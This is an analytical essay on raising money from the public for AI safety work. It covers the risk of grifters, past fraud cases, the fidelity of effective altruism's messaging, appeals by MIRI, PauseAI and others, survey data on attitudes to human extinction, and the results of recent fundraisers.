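The worry came back once people began to expect large donations from Anthropic's staff. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* argues that the bad habits of 2022 never entirely went away and that new money could make them much worse. Five months later, abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, recalled that winning a grant in the FTX period "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA", and described standards starting to slip in the same way again. One commenter agreed, reporting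 that a growing number of people and organisations seemed to be putting on an interest in effective altruism to improve their chances of funding.

The sums are larger this time. TNW estimated the new money waiting on the stock market listings of two AI companies at $40 billion a year. But the claims about grifters are still impressions. abrahamrowe admitted not knowing how accurate they were, and did not sense the massive corruption of the earlier boom. Nobody appears to have sampled old grants and worked out how many went to people who were pretending.

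### Documented fraud is rare

There are very few documented cases of fraud or misuse in AI safety fundraising. The clearest is from 2009, when the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, reported that a contractor had misappropriated $118,802. The loss seems to have wiped out the year's surplus. The contractor got the money through access to the accounts that the job required, not by feigning concern about AI to raise it. The institute's financial controls were too weak, and a charity with measurable results could have lost the money in the same way.

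The largest dispute is over OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the good of humanity. Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and later accused its leaders of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to decide he had sued after the three-year limit had passed. The judge accepted this finding and dismissed his claim that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had misused the gift.

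The FTX fraud is a different kind of case, because the criminal was a donor and most of the victims were customers of his exchange.

Other kinds of charity supply more lurid examples. In Georgia, the secretary of state accused the SDG Impact Fund, which claimed to manage more than $10 billion for donors, of spending their money on school fees, travel and property for its chief executive. WSB-TV's *Georgia charity claiming $10B in assets barred after donor fund misuse allegations* describes a man who put in $1.9 million, a fifth of everything he owned, to help build a church and monastery that never received the money. The fund did not ask for a hearing, so the order barring it from operating as a charity in Georgia became final. Being able to name the exact building they wanted to pay for did not protect the fund's donors.

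The short list of cases in AI safety is somewhat reassuring, but charities have a strong reason to keep quiet about theft. The Singularity Institute's board expected donors to punish it for reporting its loss, and discussed this before reporting it. One participant in that discussion later said that people who embezzle from charities typically steal from several before one is willing to accept the embarrassment of reporting them. Another person in the same conversation knew of a charity that had lost more and told nobody.

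Worthless work leaves even less evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who takes a $60,000 grant, reads a bit about AI, and writes a weak paper has probably broken no law. They might be a grifter, or they might have tried hard and failed.

### Would funders notice?

A common reply to Kuhn was that the money is much harder to get than the anecdotes suggest. Acceptance rates partly support this. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 19.3 per cent, or 159 out of 825, for the next 11 months.

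The FTX Future Fund was stricter still in its open call, where it funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4 per cent. That rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost anyone could get funding. But the fund also gave more than 100 people their own budgets and let them propose grants. It usually reviewed these proposals within 72 hours, mainly checking for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community. Someone who knew one of those people may have found it far easier to get a grant than a stranger applying through the open call. The fund kept the names of those with budgets private, which some forum readers thought was wise because applicants would otherwise tailor proposals to each one's opinions.

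A low acceptance rate doesn't by itself protect a fund from grifters. In the model above, protection depends on accepting grifters at a lower rate than honest applicants. A fund that rejects 80 per cent of each group ends up with the same proportion of grifters as one that accepts everybody.

Strict selection can even help pretenders. One commenter on Kuhn's post compared it to a technology company that hires only the very best performers in its interviews. The company may find that most of them looked up the questions and rehearsed the answers beforehand. If any solid performance were enough, honest candidates could get in without rehearsing. So a shortage of money also rewards pretence, and people in a poorly funded field are not necessarily sincere.

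The same commenter liked the approach of CEEALAR, a residence for effective altruists that accepted a high proportion of applicants but offered vegan food, very little money and a place in an unfashionable town. A professional con artist is unlikely to want that. A lazy person might, but that is a smaller problem. It is also harder to keep up an act in front of a housemate than in front of a funder. But AI safety groups often compete with AI companies for staff, so they can't rely on low pay to show who is sincere. A comment quoted in the replies to abrahamrowe says that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but no longer works as one.

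A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thinks that many of the biggest opportunities are neglected projects run by untested people, which are harder to evaluate and so easier to game. The commenter suggests that funders could ask applicants to show something useful they have already done about the problem that others had not. This should reduce the grifters' advantage, because research takes more work to fake than an opinion. It would also shut out some honest people who can't afford to start without the grant.

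The other main reply is that pure grifters hardly exist. Almost nobody thinks of themselves as one, and nearly everybody likes money and status a little. One commenter described people who begin honestly, have a project fail, find they can still look successful by being slightly dishonest, and become a little more dishonest each year. This seems more realistic than Kuhn's two opposing camps, and it fits Intentional Insights rather well. But a funder can't screen such people out at the start, when they are still honest, so it has to check on them later.

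Kuhn's readers disagreed about whether funders go back to check the results of their grants. One argued that a grantee eventually has to show results to get more money. Someone else asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had lost funding because they had no results, and received the name of one research centre and an allusion to others that were not public.

One commenter on the December 2025 essay worried less about petty scams than about conflicts of interest. They feared that organisations would avoid criticising the AI industry so they wouldn't put off donors who worked in it. Honest people can do this without noticing, and none of the filters above would catch it.

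### Do small donors make it worse?

All these warnings were about large donors' money. CitizenTen had in mind grants from a few rich funds, and the recent fears are about fortunes made at AI companies. A 2026 forum post complained that talking publicly about tens of billions of dollars was like putting up a billboard for scammers. A public appeal for $50 donations gives more or less the opposite impression. Somebody looking for easy money would presumably rather persuade one foundation to give $100,000 than 2,000 strangers to give $50 each.

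Small donors, however, have much less reason to check. Someone who gives $100 to a group with a 20 per cent chance of being worthless stands to lose $20 on average. A proper investigation would take days, and many people value even an hour of their time at more than $20, so it makes sense for them to give without checking or not give.

If 10,000 people do the same, they give $1 million between them and stand to lose $200,000, which would pay for a full-time reviewer. But no single donor has a reason to hire one, and each would benefit if somebody else did. If the same $1 million came from ten donors giving $100,000 each, each would stand to lose $20,000, which justifies several days of phone calls or a fee to an adviser.

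The reviewer must also reduce the risk by enough to justify the cost. One who costs $100,000 and reviews $1 million in gifts must cut the risk from 20 per cent to below 10 per cent to be worth hiring. If the reviewer handles $30 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects of a new grantmaker in a year, a cut of a third of a percentage point would cover the cost. The basic argument for pooling small gifts is that it spreads the cost of review over more money.

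Small donors would also struggle to get their money back. Musk could afford a three-week trial and still lost because he waited too long to sue, and a donor is unlikely to sue over $100. Small donors can complain to a state regulator, as the SDG Impact Fund's donors could, but regulators deal with theft and false claims and have no way to rule on whether a research agenda was any good.

In the model, an appeal to the public could plausibly increase the grifters' advantage and reduce the share of them that donors catch. Grifters tend to be good at marketing, so their advantage should be larger when donors decide based on a video or an email, and fewer of those donors will know enough to catch them. If the advantage rose from 25 to 50 per cent, donors would have to catch a third of the grifters each round to keep their share from growing. These numbers are illustrative, but the public seems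 unlikely to be better than specialists at spotting a fake.

Members of a movement do sometimes make checks that no single donation would justify. The case against Intentional Insights began as a Facebook conversation of more than 500 comments, and turning it into a document took two months and many people's work. Jeff Kaufman describes the process as crowdsourcing in *Details Behind the InIn Document* (jefftk, 2016). The contributors cared about the movement's reputation as well as their own donations. But they were insiders who knew the people and organisations involved, and they spent all that effort on one small group.

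Ordinary donors can make simpler checks, at least against theft, without having an opinion about AI. After the Singularity Institute's loss, a reader of the forum LessWrong mentioned it to a friend who was studying accounting. The friend asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's books, and they found no sign that one did. The institute replied that it was below the $2 million a year at which California requires an audit, and that it was hiring a bookkeeper so that it could have one. It also offered to set aside donations for an audit.

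The amounts at stake are small so far. Small donors probably gave well under $40 million to catastrophic-risk work through the main giving organisations in 2025. If a fifth of that went to worthless recipients, the loss would be less than $8 million. A specialist funder that gave out $1 billion and wasted 1 per cent of it would lose $10 million.

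## What does asking the public for money do to the message?

Most people who read a request for money give nothing, but they still come away with some idea of what AI safety is. So a public appeal is also a kind of advertising, and some people in effective altruism have worried more about the impression it leaves than about wasted donations.

In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked on building the movement at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), described this worry in what became known as the fidelity model. Fidelity is how much of an idea's content and nuance survives as people pass it on. Vaughan compared the spread of ideas to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. Most of the message would survive if the players wrote it down, and all of it would if they forwarded an email.

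Vaughan judged a communication channel by four things: how many ideas it can hold, how deeply it can explain them, whether the audience can give feedback, and whether people in that setting tend to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation or a conference lasting several days does well.

The main example was earning to give, the idea that some people do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. Its promoters had written a philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis on it and presented it as one option among several, but the press ran headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." In *Our mistakes*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours says it deeply regrets having held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of someone earning to give.

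The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concludes that a concern for conveying ideas faithfully favours meetings, local groups and careful research articles over the mass media. It also distinguishes knowing about an idea from viewing it favourably. A crude article may introduce people to an idea but make them dislike it, and then they may not listen to a better version.

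An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose that 30 people in 100 would agree after a careful conversation, but only five would agree after reading a headline, and that the headline would put half of the other 25 off for good. If careful conversations could reach everybody, the headline would cut the final number of supporters from 30 to about 17. But if they could reach only one person in 100, the headline would produce far more supporters. With these numbers, avoiding the headline produces more supporters only if careful conversations would reach more than about 29 per cent of the public. This assumes that someone who agrees with a headline is no worse a supporter than someone who understands the argument, which Vaughan would not have accepted.

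Outside research gives some support for preferring small groups. PNAS's *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas* (2021) describes a simulation by the sociologists Guilbeault and Centola, who assumed that people adopt a complex idea only once enough of their neighbours have. In their model, such ideas spread from close groups whose members support one another.

### The trouble with keeping quiet

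Critics of this caution argue that if a movement doesn't describe itself, other people will do so for it. One critic, who had trained activists to use social media, accepted most of Vaughan's model but thought that avoiding social media let people with a distorted picture of the movement describe it instead.

Early on, a journalist from the Economist came to write about CEEALAR, the residence for effective altruists. The people there turned him away at the door, and he published his article anyway. One person involved thought the refusal had made the article worse. The person who had urged caution was worried about misleading coverage and attracting freeloaders, but later wasn't sure it had been the right decision.

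Careful channels can mislead people too. *The career and the community* (2019) describes how the movement told its members that it was "talent-constrained", meaning short of good people more than of money. Many talented graduates took this to mean that jobs were waiting for them, and became disillusioned when they couldn't find one. Corrections can also mislead. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* points out that repeating "EA is not all about earning to give" affects people who look in once a year differently from regular readers, who never thought it was. It says that 80,000 Hours probably created a new misconception while trying to remove the old one.

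Another objection is that some ideas are simple enough to reach a wide audience without being distorted. Vaughan later agreed that spreading the idea of effective giving widely carried little risk, because it is close to what most people already believe about charity and earlier attempts had done no obvious harm.

It is less clear that this applies to catastrophic-risk work. "Give to charities that do a lot of good" changes little when people repeat it, but "There may be a 10 per cent chance of something terrible, and this project has a small chance of making it less likely" can easily become "AI is going to kill us all".

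The harm from misunderstanding the argument depends on what people do next. If a donor misunderstands it and gives $50 to a pooled fund, the fund's specialists will spend the money just as well. But a student who chooses a career because of the same misunderstanding may lose years. Conveying the argument accurately therefore matters less for raising money than for recruiting researchers, unless donors have to choose between projects themselves or repeat what they have heard to many people.

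### Three appeals

Two linked nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute (AIGSI) and the AI Safety and Governance Fund (AISGF), call their work "literally the most effective way to spend money right now" in their appeal, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*. They run online advertisements about the danger of AI and a chatbot that argues with sceptics. They report that about 5 per cent of people who see their best advertisements click on them, roughly ten times the usual rate on Reddit, at a cost as low as 10 cents a click.

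The evidence that people change their minds is weaker. AI Safety and Governance Fund's *AI could end humanity* reports that the chatbot's users gave an average score of 4.46 out of 10 in answer to "How helpful was this?", on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". It describes them as having moved "nearly halfway" towards completely changing their minds, but someone could find the chatbot fairly helpful, choose 5, and believe exactly what they believed before. One person who chose 0 explained that they had already been convinced. In an earlier request for funding, the group acknowledged that it did not know how much people's views changed in the long run and would need a bigger budget to find out.

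The claim to be the best use of money is more plausible than it sounds, at least in comparison with global health. A good health programme can save a life for about $5,000, which would buy 50,000 clicks at 10 cents each. With eight billion people alive, those clicks would do as much good if they lowered the chance of human extinction by one in eight billion, but nobody can tell whether they do. To be the best use of money, the work would also have to do more good than every other AI safety project, and the statistics compare the advertisements only with other advertisements.

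A reader can at least try the chatbot and judge its arguments. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), an outside review by an individual donor, listed the fund among its top candidates. The donor had seen the fund's plans for using its results but agreed not to publish them, so others could not assess that part of the case.

In December 2025, MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a $6 million target (MIRI, 2025). It quoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

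This slogan is a hard case for the fidelity model because it is short and frightening but accurately conveys what its authors think. A new reader doesn't learn from it how widely other people's estimates vary. Mikhail Samin, who runs AIGSI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 70 to 85 per cent, while others who take the risk seriously put it much lower.

As support, MIRI pointed to the book's place on the bestseller list and to members of Congress who had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking. It did not name the members, so readers could not ask them. It admitted that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently. The finances were much easier to check, because anyone can compare them with the tax returns that American charities have to make public. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $2.6 million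 for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. It later reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had missed its target.

On an effective altruist forum, a reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced, what each project had cost and which ones had failed. A MIRI employee replied that the institute tries many strange things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want to buy a clear, known product should give it less money. The employee was unusually frank about one failure, but only after the reader pressed for examples. It was a research push in 2020 and 2021 that had involved many people and produced essentially nothing.

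PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, made a much smaller request in the same month. It asked for €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers stipends of €175 a month through 2026, which is exactly enough for ten people for 12 months. A year later, a donor could find out whether ten people had received the money and what they had organised. It would be harder to find out whether they would have done the same work unpaid.

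PauseAI told donors that other supporters would match their gifts up to the target, so anything they gave would make "TWICE the difference". That is true only if the matching donors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something useless. MIRI's appeal also had a match, but it explained that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay its $1.6 million only to the extent that other people gave. Even so, the fund might have given any money it withheld from MIRI to another AI safety group.

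Some appeals rely on specialists instead of trying to prove their case to the reader. Forethought is a research group that studies questions such as what character AI systems should have. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) mentions that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated the group and recommend it to donors. This endorsement can be repeated with little distortion, and a reader can confirm it by asking the two organizations.

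### The charge of bait-and-switch

An appeal can describe one cause accurately while the people behind it care mostly about another. In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses effective altruism's founders of planning from the first day to attract donors and recruits with global poverty and then move them on to AI risk.

Most of the evidence comes from research by Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in Antwerp. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) analysed 4,836 documents that people in and around the movement had published online. It distinguishes a public-facing version of effective altruism, about giving to the world's poorest people, from a core version, about AI and the long-term future. Phrases like "doing good" fit both, so a newcomer could move from one to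 the other without noticing that the meaning had changed.

Some of the quotations are damaging. In 2011 a high-school student said that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours only talked about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right for its public face, and that committed members could hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only as a way to get people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

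One member who agreed with the focus on the far future still said in 2018 that the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Another took several years to accept longtermism but never felt duped.

Effective altruists answer that their aims were public and their priorities followed their arguments. Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote on an open forum in 2012 that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and are often then convinced by the case for reducing existential risk. By 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked AI at the top of its list of problems. On this view, effective altruists are trying to work out how to do the most good, and those who make different assumptions about the future will reach different answers. Someone can honestly recommend bed nets and then change their mind after hearing a better argument. Gleiberman does not doubt that the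 people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

This answer deals fairly well with the idea of a secret plan, since conspirators would hardly have discussed it on public forums for ten years. It deals less well with the complaint that introductions were selective. A person who read a newspaper column about malaria in 2014 was unlikely to have seen the forum posts. Still, people who gave to a malaria charity paid for bed nets, whatever the columnist thought about AI. And global health still receives more of the movement's money than AI does, which would be an expensive way to keep up appearances. (Oliver Habryka did once say that his main reason for not wanting the movement to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would break implicit promises to outsiders.)

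The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later made something like the opposite mistake. Its *Our mistakes* acknowledges that CEA's 2018 handbook, which was meant to represent the movement, gave AI far more space than any other cause and said little about why many members preferred global health.

The episode is a reason for AI safety groups to ask for money openly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the public face of effective altruism, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately understandable as good. Ten years later he put the risk in the title of a book. People may find an appeal like MIRI's unconvincing or alarmist, but they know from the first line which cause their money would support.

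### Who gains from alarm?

Weiss-Blatt also suggests that the movement's leaders used the fear of AI to get rich. Gleiberman makes the narrower point that donations for AI risk often go to the movement's own members, as salaries, scholarships and help with living costs, while donations for global health go to strangers in poor countries. About two-thirds of MIRI's 2026 budget goes to staff, which fits this point. But research and advocacy are mostly done through people's time, and a cancer institute also spends a lot on salaries.

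A common reply is that technically skilled staff who wanted to get rich would join an AI company, where they could earn more, rather than warn people about AI. This is persuasive for machine-learning researchers but less so for writers, organisers and managers, who may not have that option. It also does not account for the fame and influence that raising the alarm can bring.

The appeals give little sign that the people making them are getting rich. AIGSI and AISGF report that nobody there receives a salary, even those working full time. PauseAI's stipend would not cover a month's rent in most European cities. MIRI expects to spend more on producing and promoting the book than it will ever earn from it. This doesn't rule out a milder bias, since people who have built their careers on a danger may find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

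### What an honest appeal would have to state

The figure most often missing is the chance of success. Samin's 70 to 85 per cent is the chance of a disaster, not the chance that an advertising campaign would help prevent one. Groups may already have rough estimates. The MIRI employee said that staff estimates of a project's chance of working turn out to be pretty accurate. If MIRI published those estimates before each project and the results afterwards, donors could check how accurate they are.

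An honest appeal would also tell donors what informed people disagree about, even though donors don't need to settle the dispute. People replying to MIRI's fundraiser quoted Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, in which she complained that MIRI's argument had hardly changed since 2008 even though AI systems now work completely differently. The employee answered that the argument never depended on how the systems were built.

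Spending is the easiest part to report, and several groups already report it well. *One year of PauseAI UK*, for example, puts the group's costs at around £100,000 a year and gives the date when its funding runs out.

Few appeals explain what would count as failure. PauseAI US is an American charity that wants an international treaty to pause AI development. Its appeal, *Donate to help Pause AI*, says the charity can do good even if it never gets the treaty, mostly by making moderate safety measures more acceptable to politicians. That may well be true, but it is hard to think of a result that would prove it wrong. PauseAI US's request for $10,000 to pay for two years of software that helps supporters call their representatives is easier to judge, because a donor can ask how many calls the supporters made.

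An appeal could include all of this and still take less than a minute to read. For example, a group planning an advertising campaign could tell readers that $50,000 will buy about 500,000 visits to a page about AI risk, that it sees a one in 20 chance of the campaign helping to pass a law, and that many AI researchers think extinction is very unlikely. It could add that a month later it will survey some of the visitors, along with similar people who never saw the advertisements, and will end the campaign if the two groups' views are the same.

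## Do ordinary people give to this work when asked?

An honest, clear appeal can still raise very little. Psychologists have studied in some detail what the public thinks about human extinction, but they have rarely tested whether people will give money to prevent it. Most of the evidence about giving comes from charities that ran a fundraiser and published the result.

### How bad would extinction be?

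Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people agree that this is the order from best to worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 per cent dead and extinction. He thought the second difference was greater, since survivors could rebuild, but he expected most people to choose the first.

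The researchers put the question to 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants saw the plain version, while others saw one in which the victims were zebras or one in which people became sterile instead of dying. Another group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The last group read that the future would be a utopia without war, crime or sadness. The table shows how many people thought the step to extinction was the bigger one, out of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

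| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public and the students, every change made a clear difference except sterility in the American sample, where the difference could be due to chance. The utopia made no clear difference to people focused on existential risk, most of whom agreed with Parfit anyway. The researchers think people consider the victims first, and nearly as many people die in the smaller catastrophe as in the larger one. When there is less suffering to think about, or when someone mentions the future, more people notice what else extinction would destroy.

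Most people don't start out as longtermists, although a short reminder roughly doubled the number who agreed with Parfit. Only the prospect of a utopia persuaded a clear majority of the public, and fundraisers can't honestly promise that.

The last column suggests that people who work on these risks are poor judges of what will persuade everyone else, though the 86 per cent figure comes from only 28 people. An appeal for AI safety doesn't have to mention future generations.

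### A priority until it has competition

Another survey, by Schubert and colleagues, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad. On average, participants also rated work to prevent it as more important to fund than areas of government spending such as education and health care. Later research suggests that the answer depends on how the question is asked.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. About 63 per cent agreed. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk, which would be more than $10 trillion a year. A person who gave the same share of a $50,000 income would give $5,500.

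The researchers then asked a different group of 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue, so quite a few people must have ranked it at or near the top. That matters for fundraising because a charity can do well with support from a small minority.

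People ranked extinction low even though they did not think it was nearly impossible. The median American put the chance of it this century at 5 per cent. When asked how likely it would have to be to deserve first place, Americans gave a median answer of 30 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by considering a risk to a city of one million people, which made the danger to the whole world look larger by comparison. The median probability of extinction at which they would put preventing it first was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. But when choosing between spending on preventing extinction and on ordinary problems like homelessness, they favoured preventing extinction about as much as the others did.

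The second experiment had 568 participants, some of whom took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on expected value, the calculation behind Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving. About 85 per cent of those who took the lesson solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told everyone in this group to use the method in the rest of the survey. The group's priorities were almost identical to those of participants who had not taken the lesson, and its median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 per cent compared with 12. This is some evidence against the idea that the public would pay for speculative work if somebody explained the arithmetic.

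Participants' views on who can reduce the risk may matter more for donations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated governments' ability to reduce it at 5.8, companies' at 4.9, nonprofits' at 3.9 and typical citizens' at 3.0. Someone very worried about extinction could still reasonably conclude that dealing with it is the government's job.

These surveys took place between July 2022 and March 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so people may answer differently if asked about AI today. The participants also risked nothing by answering. No published experiment seems to have offered members of the public a choice between keeping real money and giving it to an AI safety group.

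### What committed donors do with their money

People who already give through effective altruist organisations have given most of their money to other causes, though they should be much easier to persuade than the general public because many of them know the arguments well. As described earlier, members of Giving What We Can gave about a tenth of their 2021 donations to longtermist causes. The University of Oxford (2022) reported that the two most prominent funds among members were both for global health and had together received $14.7 million from them.

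Giving What We Can has since grown to roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers, who record more than $80 million a year in donations, according to *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*. If a tenth of that still went to longtermist causes, it would come to about $8 million, or a little over 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The share may well have risen, but even a quarter would be only $20 million. Charities also can't assume that these donors will keep giving at the same rate, because an earlier evaluation by Giving What We Can found that the average pledger's donations fall over time.

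Respondents to the *EA Survey*, a questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement, were asked how they would divide resources between causes. On average, they would give 30 per cent to global health, 23 per cent to AI risks, 19 per cent to farm animals and 16 per cent to other existential risks. Catastrophic risks would therefore receive 39 per cent, almost four times the share that Giving What We Can's members gave them in 2021.

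The two groups are different people, so individuals may not be failing to act on their beliefs. Someone can sensibly want more spending on AI safety and still give to a malaria charity, because a donor who expects billionaires to cover AI can do more good by funding something billionaires neglect. It is also easier to find a good health charity. According to Moore, Founders Pledge is the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risks, while donors to global health can follow GiveWell.

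A pooled fund such as Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund removes some of that difficulty. In 2025, Longview raised $1.5 million for the fund from 2,171 donors, about 3 per cent of the more than $50 million it directed that year. GiveWell had about 23,000 donors who each gave less than $1,000 that year, more than ten times as many as the fund had in total.

### What recent fundraisers raised

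MIRI has published the most detailed results. Its December 2025 appeal had a target of $6 million and raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus the full $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than $580,000 arrived on the last day of the year.

MIRI describes these people as small donors, but their average gift was about $5,150. Around 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 gave an average of $1,000, which is only a guess, they supplied $300,000, or a sixth of what the donors gave. Just over half the donors were new. They gave about $3,500 each on average, which made up 38 per cent of the money, while returning donors gave an average of about $7,200.

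The number of donors looks less impressive next to older fundraisers. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete* (2015) reports 263 donors, and its *Fundraising success* (2018) reports 358 for the December 2017 appeal. The table lists these alongside the Emerging Challenges Fund and PauseAI US's request for $10,000 to buy software.

| Appeal | Given by donors | Number of donors | Average gift |
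|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2015 | $632,000 | 263 | $2,400 |
| MIRI, December 2017 | $2.5M | 358 | $7,000 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $1.8M | about 350 | $5,150 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, all of 2025 | $1.5M | 2,171 | $690 |
| PauseAI US, software | $6,375 | 9 | $710 |

MIRI's appeal drew about as many donors in 2025 as in 2017, even though chatbots had come into wide use and MIRI's leaders had written a bestseller about the dangers of AI. Excluding matching funds, donors gave less in 2025 than in 2017. MIRI calls the 2025 appeal its strongest ever, which is true only if the match is included.

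Several things besides public indifference could explain this. MIRI had not held a fundraiser for six years and had changed its strategy in the meantime. Cryptocurrency prices were also down, and people who hold cryptocurrency have been generous to MIRI in good years. MIRI also counts all its anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is probably somewhat higher. And AI safety donors have many more charities to choose from than they did in 2017, so the field could have gained supporters without MIRI getting any of them.

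Two wealthy donors then solved MIRI's funding problem. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Matching Moskovitz's gift would take 200,000 people giving $50 each. Still, the public appeal may have helped bring in the anonymous gift, since the donor offered to fill a gap that MIRI had announced publicly.

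Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's nonprofit, runs the forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. In late 2024 it asked its readers for $3 million because most of its earlier funders could no longer support it or expected to give less. It had raised over $2.1 million when the appeal closed in January 2025, just above the $2 million it thought it needed to avoid closing or making very deep cuts. It has had to ask again since, and in June 2026 its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million, though this may leave out gifts made by other routes.

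This is a lot of money for a website to raise from its readers, but they were hardly representative of the public. Several people who announced gifts of between $3,000 and $10,000 explained that the forum had been valuable to them. One chose $3,000, reasoning that the site would probably have enough money if everyone who used it followed a similar policy. These gifts are more like listeners' donations to a favourite radio station than strangers' responses to an appeal about AI.

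Protest groups are a better test, because they want large numbers of ordinary supporters. In late 2024, PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to keep operating until mid-2025. It raised $100,000, which it described as more than a third of what it needed for the year.

PauseAI UK raised about £5,000 soon after announcing that it was running out of money. In a later appeal, it reported receiving about £13,000 over two months from individual donors and members. At that rate, donations would cover more than three quarters of the £100,000 it spends a year, but they often drop off after an emergency appeal.

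About 300 people joined PauseAI UK's largest march, in February 2026, and half of them came from another group, Pull the Plug, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. If the other 150 had to cover all of the branch's costs, each would have to give around £56 a month. If the branch had 10,000 members, the number of volunteers it hopes to have one day, each would have to give less than £1 a month.

Political groups can raise far more. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But that total could have come from a few large donors or many small ones, so it is not evidence of wide public giving.

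### Many worry and few pay

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, collected several polls in a post about public outreach. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22 per cent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 44 per cent thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. But in the Rethink Priorities survey, 72 per cent worried about AI only a little or not at all. Evidently, some people believe AI could well kill everyone but don't worry much about it.

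The other 28 per cent are still more than 70 million worried American adults. MIRI's appeal and the Emerging Challenges Fund together had about 2,500 donors in 2025. Even if all of them were American and nobody gave to both, that would be about one donor for every 29,000 worried adults. Other charities have donors too, but even a total of 25,000 would be only about one for every 2,900.

Party politics is unlikely to be the main obstacle to public donations. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* surveyed 4,890 American adults about ten charitable causes and found that ratings of AI risk differed much less by party than ratings of climate change did. The party gap for AI risk was closer to the one for cancer research.

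A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone has asked these people for money. The fundraisers above mostly reached readers of specialist forums, existing supporters and their friends. MIRI published the number of donors but no estimate of how many people saw the request. If 10,000 people saw it, 3.5 per cent gave, and a wider appeal would look promising. If a million saw it, 0.035 per cent gave, and a wider appeal would probably be a waste of effort.

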